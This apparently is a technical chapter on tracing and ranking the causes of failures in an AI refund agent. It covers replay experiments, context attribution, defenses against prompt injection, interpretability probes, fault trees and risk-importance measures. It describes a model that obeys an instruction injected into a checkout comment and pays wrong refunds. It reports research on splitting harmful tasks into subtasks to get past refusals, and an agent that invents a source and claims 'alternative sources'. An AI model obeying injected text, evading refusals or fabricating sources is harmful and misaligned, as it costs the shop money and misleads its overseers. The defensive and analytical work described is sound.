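| Change just before the decision | Wrong refunds in 50 replays |
|---|---|
| None, redraw only | 31 |
| Injected sentence deleted | 2 |
| Customer notes deleted | 30 |
| Another model from here on | 9 |

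The injected sentence accounts for nearly all the wrong refunds, and the notes make no measurable difference. Replacing the model would also prevent most of them. These results don't compete with each other, because this model obeyed the sentence and the other model usually would not have. The shop can't stop customers from writing such sentences, so it would have to change the model or keep the text away from it. (Which words in a long context swayed the decision is a finer question, and deleting one passage at a time is only the crudest way to answer it.)

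The investigator should also test the components that act after the decision, because resampling the model's choices will not reveal a component that failed to stop the harm. The permission check, for example, returns the same result every time. To test it, the shop can set the action to a wrong refund request, replay from there, and see whether the check blocks the request. If it doesn't, the check needs repair even though it played no part in the decision.

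The point-of-commitment rule can select a correct decision. In the double refund, the model's request was correct, and the retry loop caused the second payment. If the investigator resamples the request, the agent may sometimes ask the customer a question instead of paying, and those replays end without a double refund. The request is then the latest model step with a clear effect, so the rule would select it.

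To avoid this, the log has to record the scaffold's actions as well as the model's, including each retry, each approval and any text the scaffold added to the context. The investigator can then replay the run with the loop switched off, or with a confirmation that arrives in two seconds instead of eleven. Either change should result in only one payment. As in an ablation, the score should also count refunds that were owed but not paid.

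A component that caused one failure may rarely cause others. Before rewriting the retry loop or replacing the model, the shop should test the same change on a new set of conversations, including ordinary ones where the agent worked correctly.

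## Tracing one decision to its context and to the model's internals

In the invented replays of the refund decision, deleting the injected sentence prevented nearly all the wrong refunds, while deleting the customer notes changed almost nothing. Running fifty replays per passage is practical for two or three suspected passages. But a long context can hold hundreds of sentences, and any of them could be the cause, whether in the customer's request, a memory entry, a tool result or the instructions. The cause could also be something the model learned in training, which deleting text from the prompt can't remove.

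Context attribution is a quicker method for anything in the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce next, so the investigator can calculate the probability of the exact action in the log, remove or mask one passage of the prompt, and calculate it again.

### Removing one passage at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, write the score of a passage *X* for an action *Y* in a context *C* as:

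Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

A positive score means the passage made the action more likely. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the passage doubled the action's probability, and a score of 2.3 means it increased the probability tenfold. The table applies the formula to the refund request. All the figures are invented, and those for the injected sentence and the notes match the earlier replays.

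| Passage removed | Probability of the refund request | Score of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | |
| Injected sentence in the checkout comment | 0.04 | 2.74 |
| Customer's message | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Customer notes | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Refund rule | 0.70 | −0.12 |

The injected sentence made the request about 15 times as likely. The refund rule has a negative score because it slightly discouraged the request.

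Each passage needs only one calculation, and no tools have to be run. The method also works for rare actions. If the model makes a request once in 1,000 tries, 50 replays would probably never show it, but the investigator can still calculate its probability with and without each passage.

However, many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so Kim and colleagues calculate the scores with a smaller open model. This assumes that the same passages influence both models. The researchers also divide each score by the length of the action, because a long action can produce a large difference in log probability even if the probability of each word changes little.

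Duplicate passages can also hide each other's effect, as backup checks do. For example, the checkout comment and a customer note might both claim that a supervisor approved the refund. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory spread an instruction thinly over several passages. But in the multi-step attacks they examined, one passage usually turned the setup into a command, and that passage still scored high.

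### Agentic attribution

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, extend this method to whole runs and call the result agentic attribution. They aim to explain any action, even in a run that ended without an error. In their opening example, which resembles the refund agent, a customer asks about a delayed shipment, and the agent pays a refund because its memory records high ratings after earlier refunds. The customer may be pleased, so a search for failures would find nothing.

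At the trajectory level, they divide the run into components such as a message, a tool result or a piece of the agent's reasoning. They then reveal the components to the model in order and measure how much each one raises the log probability of the final action:

gain(*i*) = log P(*Y* | components 1 to *i*) − log P(*Y* | components 1 to *i* − 1)

They score each sentence in the components with the largest gains by adding two numbers. The *drop* is how much the action's log probability falls when they remove the sentence, which tests whether the sentence was necessary for the action. The *hold* compares the action's log probability given that sentence alone with its log probability given the whole context up to that point, which tests whether the sentence was sufficient.

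The gain depends on the order of events. Suppose the probability of the refund request is 0.0001 when the model has seen only the instructions and notes, 0.03 after the customer's message, and 0.62 after the order record with its injected comment. The message has a gain of 5.7 and the record a gain of 3.0, although the message scored far below the injected sentence in the table. The message has the larger gain because it introduces the order number, which the model needs to write the request. The record repeats the number, so deleting the message once the record is present lowers the probability only slightly. The component with the largest gain is therefore not always the one to fix.

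Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B. They designed seven themselves and took one from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants. In four runs the agent behaved well, for example by moving a delivery to the garage when heavy rain began. In the others it behaved badly:

- A financial assistant with instructions to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair.
- A personal assistant leaked an address after reading a malicious email.
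- A search agent gave the wrong country because of a keyword in its first results.
- A research assistant invented a training manual for a report it could not find.

The scores pointed to plausible causes. For example, the chair recommendation depended most on the user's earlier account of an expensive laptop that had helped earn $800.

To measure accuracy, Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and kept only those all five had marked. The top-ranked sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% when they used removal alone. Those figures fit 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the difference is probably two hits.

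Eight cases can show that the method works on clear examples, but not how often it fails. Even eight successes in eight independent cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost a third. The people who marked the sentences also judged by reading, so a high score shows agreement with human readers, who could be wrong about what caused the model's decision. A better test would plant a known cause in hundreds of runs, some of which would also contain something that looks more like the cause but isn't.

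### Scoring tools

Context attribution scores the text that a tool returned, while AgentSHAP, a method by Horovicz, scores the tool itself. AgentSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of tool combinations. It always tests removing each tool on its own, then adds random combinations. With eight tools, this takes about 130 runs instead of the 256 needed to test every combination.

Horovicz tested it on GPT-4o-mini with tools such as a calculator, a stock-price lookup and a Wikipedia search. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the response's similarity to the original by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring tool reduced it by 0.05. When Horovicz added four unrelated tools, such as an alarm and a music player, their scores averaged 0.07, compared with 0.53 for the tool the question called for. That tool ranked first for six of seven questions.

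The questions were easy, since arithmetic obviously calls for a calculator. More importantly for safety, AgentSHAP measures how similar two responses are in meaning, and a message confirming a refund the shop owes is very similar to one confirming a refund it does not owe. The shop would have to count wrong payments instead of measuring similarity.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues against using Shapley values for agents at all. The calculation needs a result for every combination of parts, but an agent without perception or planning can't do anything, so most combinations are meaningless. This objection is right about parts the agent can't run without, but it is much weaker for optional tools. An experimenter can also avoid it by replacing a part with a weaker one instead of removing it. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) proposes a version of the Shapley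 value for agents' skills that accounts for their structure.

### Detecting injected instructions

The same scores can protect an agent while it runs. When an agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as sending money, CausalArmor, built by Kim and colleagues, scores the user's request and each tool result. It flags any tool result that scores higher than the request, and the developer can make this threshold stricter or looser. Another model then removes instructions from the flagged text, and CausalArmor hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading that text. The agent then chooses again.

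AgentDojo tests agents against fixed attacks. In DoomArena, the other benchmark, an attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product catalog while the agent works.

| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks, no defense (%) | Successful attacks, CausalArmor (%) | Ordinary tasks completed, no defense (%) | Ordinary tasks completed, CausalArmor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 32.5 | 0.6 | 53.6 | 56.3 |
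| Claude Sonnet 4, AgentDojo | 2.3 | 0.0 | 89.4 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AgentDojo | 5.1 | 0.1 | 92.8 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, DoomArena | 88.9 | 3.7 | 73.6 | 71.0 |

The defense stopped nearly all the attacks and made ordinary tasks 22% to 38% slower. But the two stronger models' completion rates on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell by six or seven percentage points, a noticeable loss for a shop whose customers are mostly honest.

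*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a replay instead of probabilities, so it works with commercial models. Before a tool call runs, AttriGuard repeats the step with the outside text rewritten to weaken any commands while keeping the facts. If the agent still makes essentially the same call, the call goes ahead. If not, AttriGuard assumes the outside text was controlling the agent.

In tests on four models, no fixed attack succeeded, ordinary performance fell by about 3%, and the agent used about twice as many tokens. When an automated attacker had information about the defense and could keep trying, 6.6% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5, compared with at least 29.5% for the other defenses tested that way.

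### Influence is not fault

Both systems assume that the user's request should be the main cause of an important action. That is often false for the refund agent. The customer asks for the refund, but the return date in the order record should decide whether the shop pays it, so a correct refund may depend more on a tool result than on the customer's request.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send money to Alice. The user supplies Alice's account number in one version, and the agent looks it up in the other. The payment is identical and equally authorized in both. Ahad and colleagues built 24 such pairs and scored them with a reconstruction of the CausalArmor score, because the original code was not available.

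Moving the number from the request to the tool result made the payment look more like an attack in all 24 pairs. With Llama as the scoring model, the average shift was 1.18. Replacing Alice with an unauthorized recipient shifted the score by only a further 0.53, so the score changed more for a legitimate lookup than for an unauthorized payment. A threshold with no false alarms flagged 12 of 48 unauthorized actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

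The same problem showed up in ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's side had more influence than the tools in 75.0% of decisions when the user had supplied the necessary value, but in 16.7% when the agent had to look it up. The refund agent nearly always looks up the order, so a detector of this kind would probably flag many correct refunds. A false alarm does less harm in CausalArmor than it would in a system that blocks the payment, because CausalArmor cleans the text and lets the agent try again.

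Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard itself. In matched cases, it blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. AttriGuard automatically allows a call if the replay produces exactly the same call, which happened for 57.5% of the unauthorized actions but only 29.2% of the authorized ones.

Yet AttriGuard prevented harm when the agents ran to the end of their tasks. With conflicting outside text, the unauthorized result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defense and in 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked a wrong action, the agent went on to do the right thing in 12 of 13 cases, but it recovered in none of the nine cases where AttriGuard blocked a right action. So the influence of outside text on an action is useful evidence of an attack, but it isn't enough to determine whether the action was wrong.

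To judge fault, the shop also needs a standard for how each piece of text may affect a decision. It could write one line for each source before looking at any scores. For example, a customer's message may start a refund and the return date may determine whether it is granted, but a checkout comment may not affect either step. The same high score would then indicate a fault for the comment but not for the return date.

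Even a permitted influence can carry an error from elsewhere. If the error began when the warehouse scanned the wrong parcel, the order record will still have a high score and the lookup tool will have worked correctly.

### The reason the agent gives

The agent's explanation of why it paid can be fluent and false, because a model writes it in the same way as any other text. Asking for an explanation would be much easier than tracing the decision, but AttriGuard (He et al.) rejects this approach because an agent under an attacker's control can produce a justification for the attack.

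In the study by Qian and colleagues, for example, the agent searched for a report, found nothing relevant, and then invented a training manual, claiming to have used "alternative sources". Attribution showed that the manual depended mainly on the user's request, which had described the report's findings in detail.

But an explanation written *before* an action can affect that action, even if the explanation is false, because it becomes part of the context. In one run described by Kim and colleagues, a landlord's notice contained an injected command to make a payment. The defense removed the command, but the agent had already written that the payment was necessary, and it later sent the money. Across all tests of CausalArmor, leaving such reasoning visible raised the rate of successful attacks from 0.29% to 1.75%.

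The written reasoning should therefore be tested too. Suppose the refund agent writes that it is paying because the customer returned the item within 30 days. The shop can change the return date in a test copy, delete the sentence of reasoning, and let the model choose again. If the model still requests the refund every time, the date did not decide the outcome.

### What probes, features and circuits return

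Context attribution shows which text changed a decision but not why that text had so much influence. To find out, researchers examine activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer.

| Method | How it works | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Researchers train a small classifier on activations from labelled examples | A score, such as the chance that the next step needs a tool |
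| Learned features | A second network rewrites the activations as a few active items from a large dictionary | A list of active items, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate each one |
| Circuit tracing | Researchers follow how parts of early layers affect parts of later layers | A diagram of the path from the input to the output |

All of these methods can find patterns that do not affect the decision. The usual check is to change the activations and see whether the model acts differently.

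In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) combined probes with learned features to monitor agents. Their probes read two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, just before each action. One probe estimates whether the step needs a tool. The other estimates whether the next tool call carries low risk (such as a lookup), medium risk, or high risk (such as sending a message to an outsider).

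Such a monitor could pause a refund before the money moves. However, when Tatsat and Shater switched off the most important features, they reran only the probe, not the model. The result shows which features the monitor relies on, and they leave testing whether the model relies on the same ones to future work.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a piece of code but answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same code. They averaged the difference in activations over 300 such pairs, at one layer and at the last position before the answer. Adding this average to the activations for "discuss" requests made the model call a tool every time, and subtracting it from those for "write" requests stopped every call.

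The effect was weaker but still present in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the average stopped 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it produced calls in 70.0% of turns where the model would have replied in text. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

Gong and colleagues then asked where the tendency to call tools came from. The learned features suggested that the tendency is already there and that words like "discuss" suppress it, rather than words like "write" creating it. Most of it came from the scaffold, especially the template that shows the model how to format a tool call. The model almost never called a tool without the template, and nearly always called one when given the template alone, whatever the request. They also searched for a circuit and identified parts that matter to the decision, but reproducing the decision accurately took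 computation spread widely across the model.

A model might also have a constant bias toward calling tools, regardless of context. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses learned features to estimate this bias, then tests the estimate by shifting the activations in the opposite direction.

The study closest to the injected-comment case is *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026). It trained probes to tell whether a command in the context was an instruction to follow or just data, such as a sentence in a note the user wants summarized. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored about 0.92 even when the formatting was misleading. The models could therefore represent the difference between instructions and data.

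Changing that signal did not always change the model's decision. In Qwen-2.5-7B, swapping it between two prompts never altered the choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but altered 82% to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22. On simulated attacks in a Slack workspace, editing the same signal hardly reduced the attacks' success rate from 34.6%. A different edit, derived from hijacked and resisted runs in that workspace, reduced it to 21.2%. A probe can therefore read a signal accurately at a layer where changing it has no effect, or in a task where the decision depends on something else. The models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

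### Misled by the context or disposed to act that way

Zhu and colleagues argue that no set of explanations of individual models can account for the behavior of an agentic system. They give three reasons. First, explanations of different parts come in forms that can't be combined, such as highlighted words for one part and a log of actions for another. Second, an error can take several steps to do damage. For example, a misreading at one step may limit the agent's reasoning two steps later and cause a failure five steps after that. Third, a busy system handles many requests at once, so one failure may come with thousands of partial explanations. The paper reports no experiment.

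The double refund supports them, because the retry loop, not the model, caused it. Every probe and feature could look normal, and even a flawless account of the model's internals would leave out the cause.

The injected comment is the better case for examining the model's internals. Context attribution shows that the comment raised the probability of a refund request from 0.04 to 0.62, but there are at least two explanations. The model may have mistaken the comment for an instruction from the shop. Or it may have recognized the comment as a customer's words and have learned in training to refund customers who insist. The log would be the same in both cases, but each needs a different fix. Keeping comments out of the context would protect a model that confuses them with instructions, but not one that refunds anyone who insists, since customers can insist in an ordinary message.

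A simple change to the context can help separate these two explanations, so the model's internals are not the only useful evidence. The outcomes below are predictions.

| Test | If the model mistook the comment for an instruction | If the model is disposed to pay customers who insist |
|---|---|---|
| Move the same words into the customer's message | Pays much less often | Pays about as often |
| Apply a probe for instructions and data to the comment | Reads "instruction" | Reads "data" |
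| Edit the activations so that the comment registers as data | Pays much less often | Pays about as often |

Moving the words is the easiest test, and it measures what the shop cares about. It isn't conclusive, because a model might also treat a command in the customer's message as a legitimate instruction. It would also miss a disposition that appears only in conditions nobody has thought to test. Examining the model's internals could reveal such a disposition before it shows up in behavior.

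Internal tests can also mislead. Experiments by Yu and colleagues show that a probe may read "data" correctly while the decision depends on another signal, and that an edit may fail only because it changed the wrong thing. A tendency found inside the model may also come from the scaffold. In the work of Gong and colleagues, it came from the tool-calling template. Before blaming training, the investigator should repeat the internal test with different instructions and templates.

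The shop should start by changing the context and the scaffold, which would expose both the comment and the retry loop. Looking inside the model is worth the effort when the remaining explanations require different repairs, but it also requires access to the activations. If the shop rents its model from a provider, it can move the comment into the customer's message, but only the provider can run the other two tests.

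## Ranking components when harm needs several at once

Once the shop knows which components can contribute to a wrong refund, it has to decide which to fix first. It can't decide by scoring each component alone, because some harms, such as the double refund, require several components at once.

### Safe updates that are unsafe together

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* gives an example. An agent follows the rule that members of an authorized group may use the bank accounts on a list. An update to the agent's instructions adds Bob to the group, and an update to its memory adds an account to the list. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use the account.

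To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers used existing methods that rewrite an agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools based on experience, with no attacker involved. They combined updates to different components and kept only the cases in which the original agent was safe and each update alone was safe and useful. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the two updates together caused a violation in 22 of 157 such cases. On two other benchmarks, the counts were 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243. The researchers also found 18 cases in which three updates together caused a violation even though every pair of them was safe.

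All the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers did not try to estimate how common such failures are. But the results show that approving updates one at a time can let a harmful combination through.

Tools combine in the same way. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. Of the 365 confirmed vulnerabilities, 302 needed more than one tool.

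### A proof with three capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two safe agents can be unsafe together. In the proof, a capability is anything a system can do, such as searching a database, and rules state which capabilities together give rise to another. Spera calls everything an agent can reach its closure. An analyst finds the closure by starting with the capabilities the agent has and repeatedly adding whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

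Suppose the shop has a support agent that can read customers' addresses but can't send anything outside the company, and a newsletter agent that can email anyone but can't read customer records. Leaking addresses is forbidden, and the only rule is that being able to both read addresses and email outsiders makes a leak possible.

| Starting capabilities | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Read addresses | Read addresses | Yes |
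| Email outsiders | Email outsiders | Yes |
| Both | Read addresses, email outsiders, leak addresses | No |

Spera's proof has exactly this form, with abstract labels. Three capabilities and one rule are enough.

In many software diagrams, an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is sufficient for the second. If two agents can reach a capability together in such a diagram, at least one of them can reach it alone. The shop could not draw the leak correctly, because an arrow from "read addresses" to "leak addresses" would wrongly label the support agent as unsafe, and leaving out the arrow would hide the danger.

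### What the proof depends on

Adding a node for "can read addresses and email outsiders" solves the problem with arrows. Spera accepts this but objects that such a node is not a real capability of the system. This objection matters little to an engineer who only needs the diagram to show the danger. Whatever the notation, checking components separately can miss harm that needs several of them at once.

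The proof shows that dangerous combinations can exist, but not how common they are. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-using runs contained at least one AND-condition. Most of these conditions are presumably harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary, so the figure does not measure how common dangerous combinations are. It also comes from only two datasets, and an automatic rule identified the conditions in one of them.

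A bigger limitation is that capabilities in this framework can only add to what a system can reach, so removing one can never make a safe system unsafe. But the refund agent becomes less safe if the shop removes the permission check. An analyst can account for this by listing "no working permission check" as one of the conditions for a wrong refund, but has to remember to do so. The calculation also leaves out any rule that nobody has written down.

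Spera goes too far in concluding that better component design cannot fix the problem. If the payment service detects repeated refunds by their identifiers, the retry loop and the late record can no longer combine to pay twice. This fix changes only one component, although somebody has to know about the combination to think of the fix.

Two other claims in the paper are wrong. Spera claims that each added capability brings a smaller gain as an agent acquires more, and uses this to guarantee the performance of a method that picks capabilities one at a time. But in the three-capability example, "email outsiders" adds one item to an empty set and two to a set that already contains "read addresses".

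Spera also claims that checking whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any member makes it safe, is computationally hard. By the paper's own definitions, the check takes only one closure calculation for the whole set and one for each member left out. *Listing* every minimal set can be hard, because there may be a huge number of them. Neither mistake affects the main proof.

### Requests split into harmless pieces

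A model can miss a harmful request that reaches it in pieces. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* tests this by spreading harmful requests across several files and, in some conditions, having sub-agents read them. It covers five models in 11 conditions, and the results depend heavily on the model. In one condition with sub-agents, DeepSeek V3.2 had a mean score of 0.591 (higher is worse). Gemma 4 31B did worse when a single agent read a split request, but scored close to zero whenever sub-agents were used. Qwen3.6-Plus was robust in every condition.

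So a developer can't assume that sub-agents weaken refusals, or that they don't. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports a larger effect for Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the part of a multi-agent system that operates the computer. The researchers reran tasks the model had refused when working alone. With the original instructions, attacks succeeded in 27.9% of cases, because the model did not refuse consistently. When the model received the same tasks as a sequence of subtasks, 79.1% succeeded. The researchers needed to rerun the original instructions because comparing the split tasks with the first round of refusals would have exaggerated the effect of splitting.

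A check works best at the point where all the parts of an action are combined. If the shop assigned refunds to a team of sub-agents, the permission check should still examine the whole order just before the money moves, instead of approving each sub-agent's contribution separately.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers use fault trees to represent AND-conditions. A fault tree starts with one unwanted result, the top event, and traces it down to basic events that the analyst does not break down further. An AND-gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR-gate means that one is enough. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates the method to 1961, when engineers used it to analyze a missile launch control system.

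*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) illustrates this with a "fish doorbell" in the Dutch city of Utrecht. An underwater camera shows fish waiting at a lock. The public can ring a virtual bell when they see fish, and the lock operator can also watch the video. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both miss the fish.

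A minimal cut set is a set of events that together are enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The doorbell has two minimal cut sets, one containing only the electricity failure and the other containing the two failures to notice the fish. An event that forms a cut set by itself, like the electricity failure, is a single point of failure.

For the refund agent, the shop can take its basic events from the hazard analysis (STPA) it has already done. A simple tree has two routes to a wrong refund:

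wrong refund = (injected text arrives *and* the model obeys *and* the permission check approves) *or* the retry loop pays twice

A basic event in a fault tree doesn't have to be a breakdown, although Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees because they trace harm to the failure of parts. For example, "the retry loop pays twice" can stay in the tree even though the loop follows its specification. A more detailed tree would put an AND-gate beneath that event, with the slow confirmation and the late order record as inputs.

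Suppose, using invented numbers, that injected text arrives in 2% of conversations, the model obeys it 10% of the time, and the permission check approves 20% of the resulting requests, perhaps because the order record is wrong. Suppose also that the retry loop pays twice in one conversation in 10,000.

The probability of an AND-gate is the product of its inputs' probabilities if the inputs are independent, so the injection route has a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004. Adding the 0.0001 for the retry loop gives a total of 0.0005, or one wrong refund in 2,000 conversations. Jahanian explains that adding cut sets slightly overestimates the risk, because cases where both happen are counted twice. Here the exact figure is 0.00049996, so the error is negligible.

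### Three ways to rank the same events

Reliability engineers use several measures to rank the events in a tree. Three common ones are:

- *Birnbaum importance*: the probability of harm if the event is certain, minus the probability of harm if the event is impossible.
- *Fussell-Vesely importance*: the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing the event.
- *Risk achievement worth*: the probability of harm if the event is certain, divided by the probability of harm now.

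| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text arrives | 0.02 | 0.020 | 80% | 40 |
| Model obeys | 0.1 | 0.004 | 80% | 8.2 |
| Permission check approves | 0.2 | 0.002 | 80% | 4.2 |
| Retry loop pays twice | 0.0001 | 0.9996 | 20% | 2,000 |

The retry loop ranks last by Fussell-Vesely importance but first by a wide margin on the other two measures. It causes only a fifth of today's wrong refunds because it rarely pays twice. But when it does, that alone is enough to cause a wrong refund. If a coding mistake made it pay twice every time, the risk would rise from 0.0005 to 1, about 2,000-fold.

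Caltais and colleagues define an event as *critical* in a given situation if harm occurs with it and not without it. An event's Birnbaum importance is the probability that it is critical. The permission check's decision is critical only when injected text has arrived and the model has obeyed it, which happens in 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 of conversations. A double payment by the retry loop is critical in every conversation except the 0.0004 in which the shop pays a wrong refund anyway.

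The other two measures combine Birnbaum importance with the event's probability, *p*, and the total risk:

Fussell-Vesely ≈ *p* × Birnbaum ÷ total risk

Risk achievement worth = 1 + (1 − *p*) × Birnbaum ÷ total risk

Rare events rank lower on the Fussell-Vesely measure because it multiplies by *p*, the event's probability. The formula for risk achievement worth instead multiplies by 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 for a rare event and so barely reduces its score.

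Fussell-Vesely importance is the best guide to where the shop should look for improvements now. It gives the three events on the injection route the same score, because eliminating any of them would close the route. This is also why the percentages add up to 260%, whereas Shapley values would divide the total without counting anything twice. Halving any of the three probabilities would reduce the total risk by 40%, so the shop should choose whichever is easiest to reduce. That is probably the arrival of injected text, because the shop can stop showing checkout comments to the model.

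Birnbaum importance measures how much the total risk changes when the probability of one component failing changes slightly. A one-percentage-point reduction in the probability that injected text arrives would lower the total risk by 0.0002. The same reduction in the probability that the model obeys the text would lower it by 0.00004, and in the probability that the check wrongly gives approval, by 0.00002.

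Risk achievement worth identifies the components that the shop must not allow to get worse. The retry loop may not need improving, but nobody should edit it without careful testing. The measure exaggerates the harm from a fault that staff would notice and fix, because it is calculated as if the fault would continue. Staff who read the payment log would soon notice an agent that paid every refund twice, but they would take much longer to notice that a permission check had silently stopped working.

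The permission check's ranking also depends on which routes the tree includes. In the table, switching the check off would make wrong refunds only about four times as common. But the check also blocks late returns and mistaken requests that don't involve injected text. Adding those routes would raise its importance, so a tree with few routes tends to underrate safeguards that protect against many kinds of problems.

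### When two safeguards share a cause

The calculation so far assumes that the check's mistakes are independent of the model's. Suppose the shop replaces the code in the permission check with a call to the same model that proposes refunds. In a trial with wrong requests written by staff, the new check approves 20%, the same share as the old check. But it approves 80% of the wrong requests that the model proposes, because whatever led the model to propose a refund usually leads it to approve that refund too.

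The correct formula for an AND-gate is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the shop has to use 0.8 for the second factor:

| | Check approves 20% | Check approves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Injection route | 0.0004 | 0.0016 |
| Total risk | 0.0005 | 0.0017 |
| Share from the injection route | 80% | 94% |

The injection route becomes four times as likely and the total risk rises 3.4-fold, even though both checks had the same result in the staff's trial. If the new check approved everything the model wrongly proposed, the route would be five times as likely as originally estimated. The new check is close to that worst case, so it adds very little protection.

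Some evidence suggests that models share mistakes with their reviewers. In Huyut's simulated bank, a second call to the same model did not improve the agents' handling of cases that depended on counting days. A judge built on another company's model might overlap less, but the shop would have to test it on the planner's actual mistakes. If the judge approved 80 of 100 wrong proposals, the estimate of its true approval rate for such proposals would range from about 71% to 87%, which is precise enough to rule out 20%.

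The shop can also add the shared weakness to the tree as a separate event. If one blind spot makes the model both propose and approve a refund, the route needs only two events, the injected text and the blind spot, instead of three.

Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure and have developed methods for estimating it. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton) discusses one that takes account of why parts failed together. The cause matters for the refund agent too. Two calls to one model might both be vulnerable to commands in checkout comments but make unrelated mistakes about damaged parcels, so a single figure for their overlap could be wrong for both kinds of failure.

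Dependence between failures is less of a problem when every layer has to work. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose separate checks on an agent's plan, the situation it is in, and how it carries out the plan. A failure of any one could cause harm. If each holds with a probability of 0.99, all three hold with a probability of at least 0.97, however their failures are related, because the chance that any fails is at most the sum of the three failure rates. Dependence matters more for backups, where harm occurs only if they all fail, because a shared cause can make them fail together.

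### How nuclear regulation uses these measures

American regulators have used importance measures to sort the parts of nuclear power plants since November 2004, when they adopted section 50.69 of the eCFR. In *Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Nuclear Power Plants*, Lyons and Vasavada describe this optional rule as an alternative to many "special treatment" requirements, which involve more inspection, testing and reporting than ordinary industrial practice.

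According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), each part goes into one of four classes, depending on whether it is safety-related under the plant's traditional design rules and whether it is significant in the risk analysis.

| | Significant for risk | Low significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related by design | Class 1 | Class 3 |
| Not safety-related by design | Class 2 | Class 4 |

In the refund agent, the retry loop resembles a class 2 part, and an instruction that only repeats what the permission check enforces resembles a class 3 part. The rule lets plants relax the special requirements for class 3 parts.

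The usual method comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), which the NRC accepted in a trial guide. A part is a candidate for the significant classes if it meets any of these conditions:

- its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005, or half a percent of the total risk;
- its risk achievement worth is above 2;
- a common-cause event that includes it has a risk achievement worth above 20.

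A panel of people who know the plant makes the final decision, and the numbers are only one of the things it considers. No single method suits every component. In 2023, the Electric Power Research Institute submitted a separate method to the NRC for pressure boundary components, such as pipes.

All four events in the refund agent's tree would easily pass the first two thresholds, but that doesn't make them as dangerous as parts that pass in a nuclear plant. The thresholds are relative to each system's total risk. Few parts account for half a percent of that risk in a plant with thousands of them, but nearly all do in a system with only a handful. The shop could still use the two-way classification, but it would have to set its own thresholds or simply work down the ranking.

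### Unknown probabilities, attackers and changing contexts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why nuclear methods do not transfer easily to AI. Engineers can usually specify in advance how a reactor part might fail, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, their decisions are hard to inspect, and their output can hide their errors. The paper is mainly about catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The refund agent is an easier case because every wrong refund has to go through one tool, but the shop still doesn't know most of the probabilities involved.

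Data on harm that AI systems have caused is also scarce, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) asks experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A program then repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

Even a rough version of this shows whether a ranking is reliable. Suppose the shop knows only that the model obeys injected text between 1% and 30% of the time. At 30%, the injection route accounts for 92% of the risk. At 1%, it accounts for 29%, and the retry loop accounts for most of the rest. The two routes contribute equally at 2.5%, so the shop needs to find out whether the true rate is above or below that. A few hundred test conversations with injected text would probably be enough.

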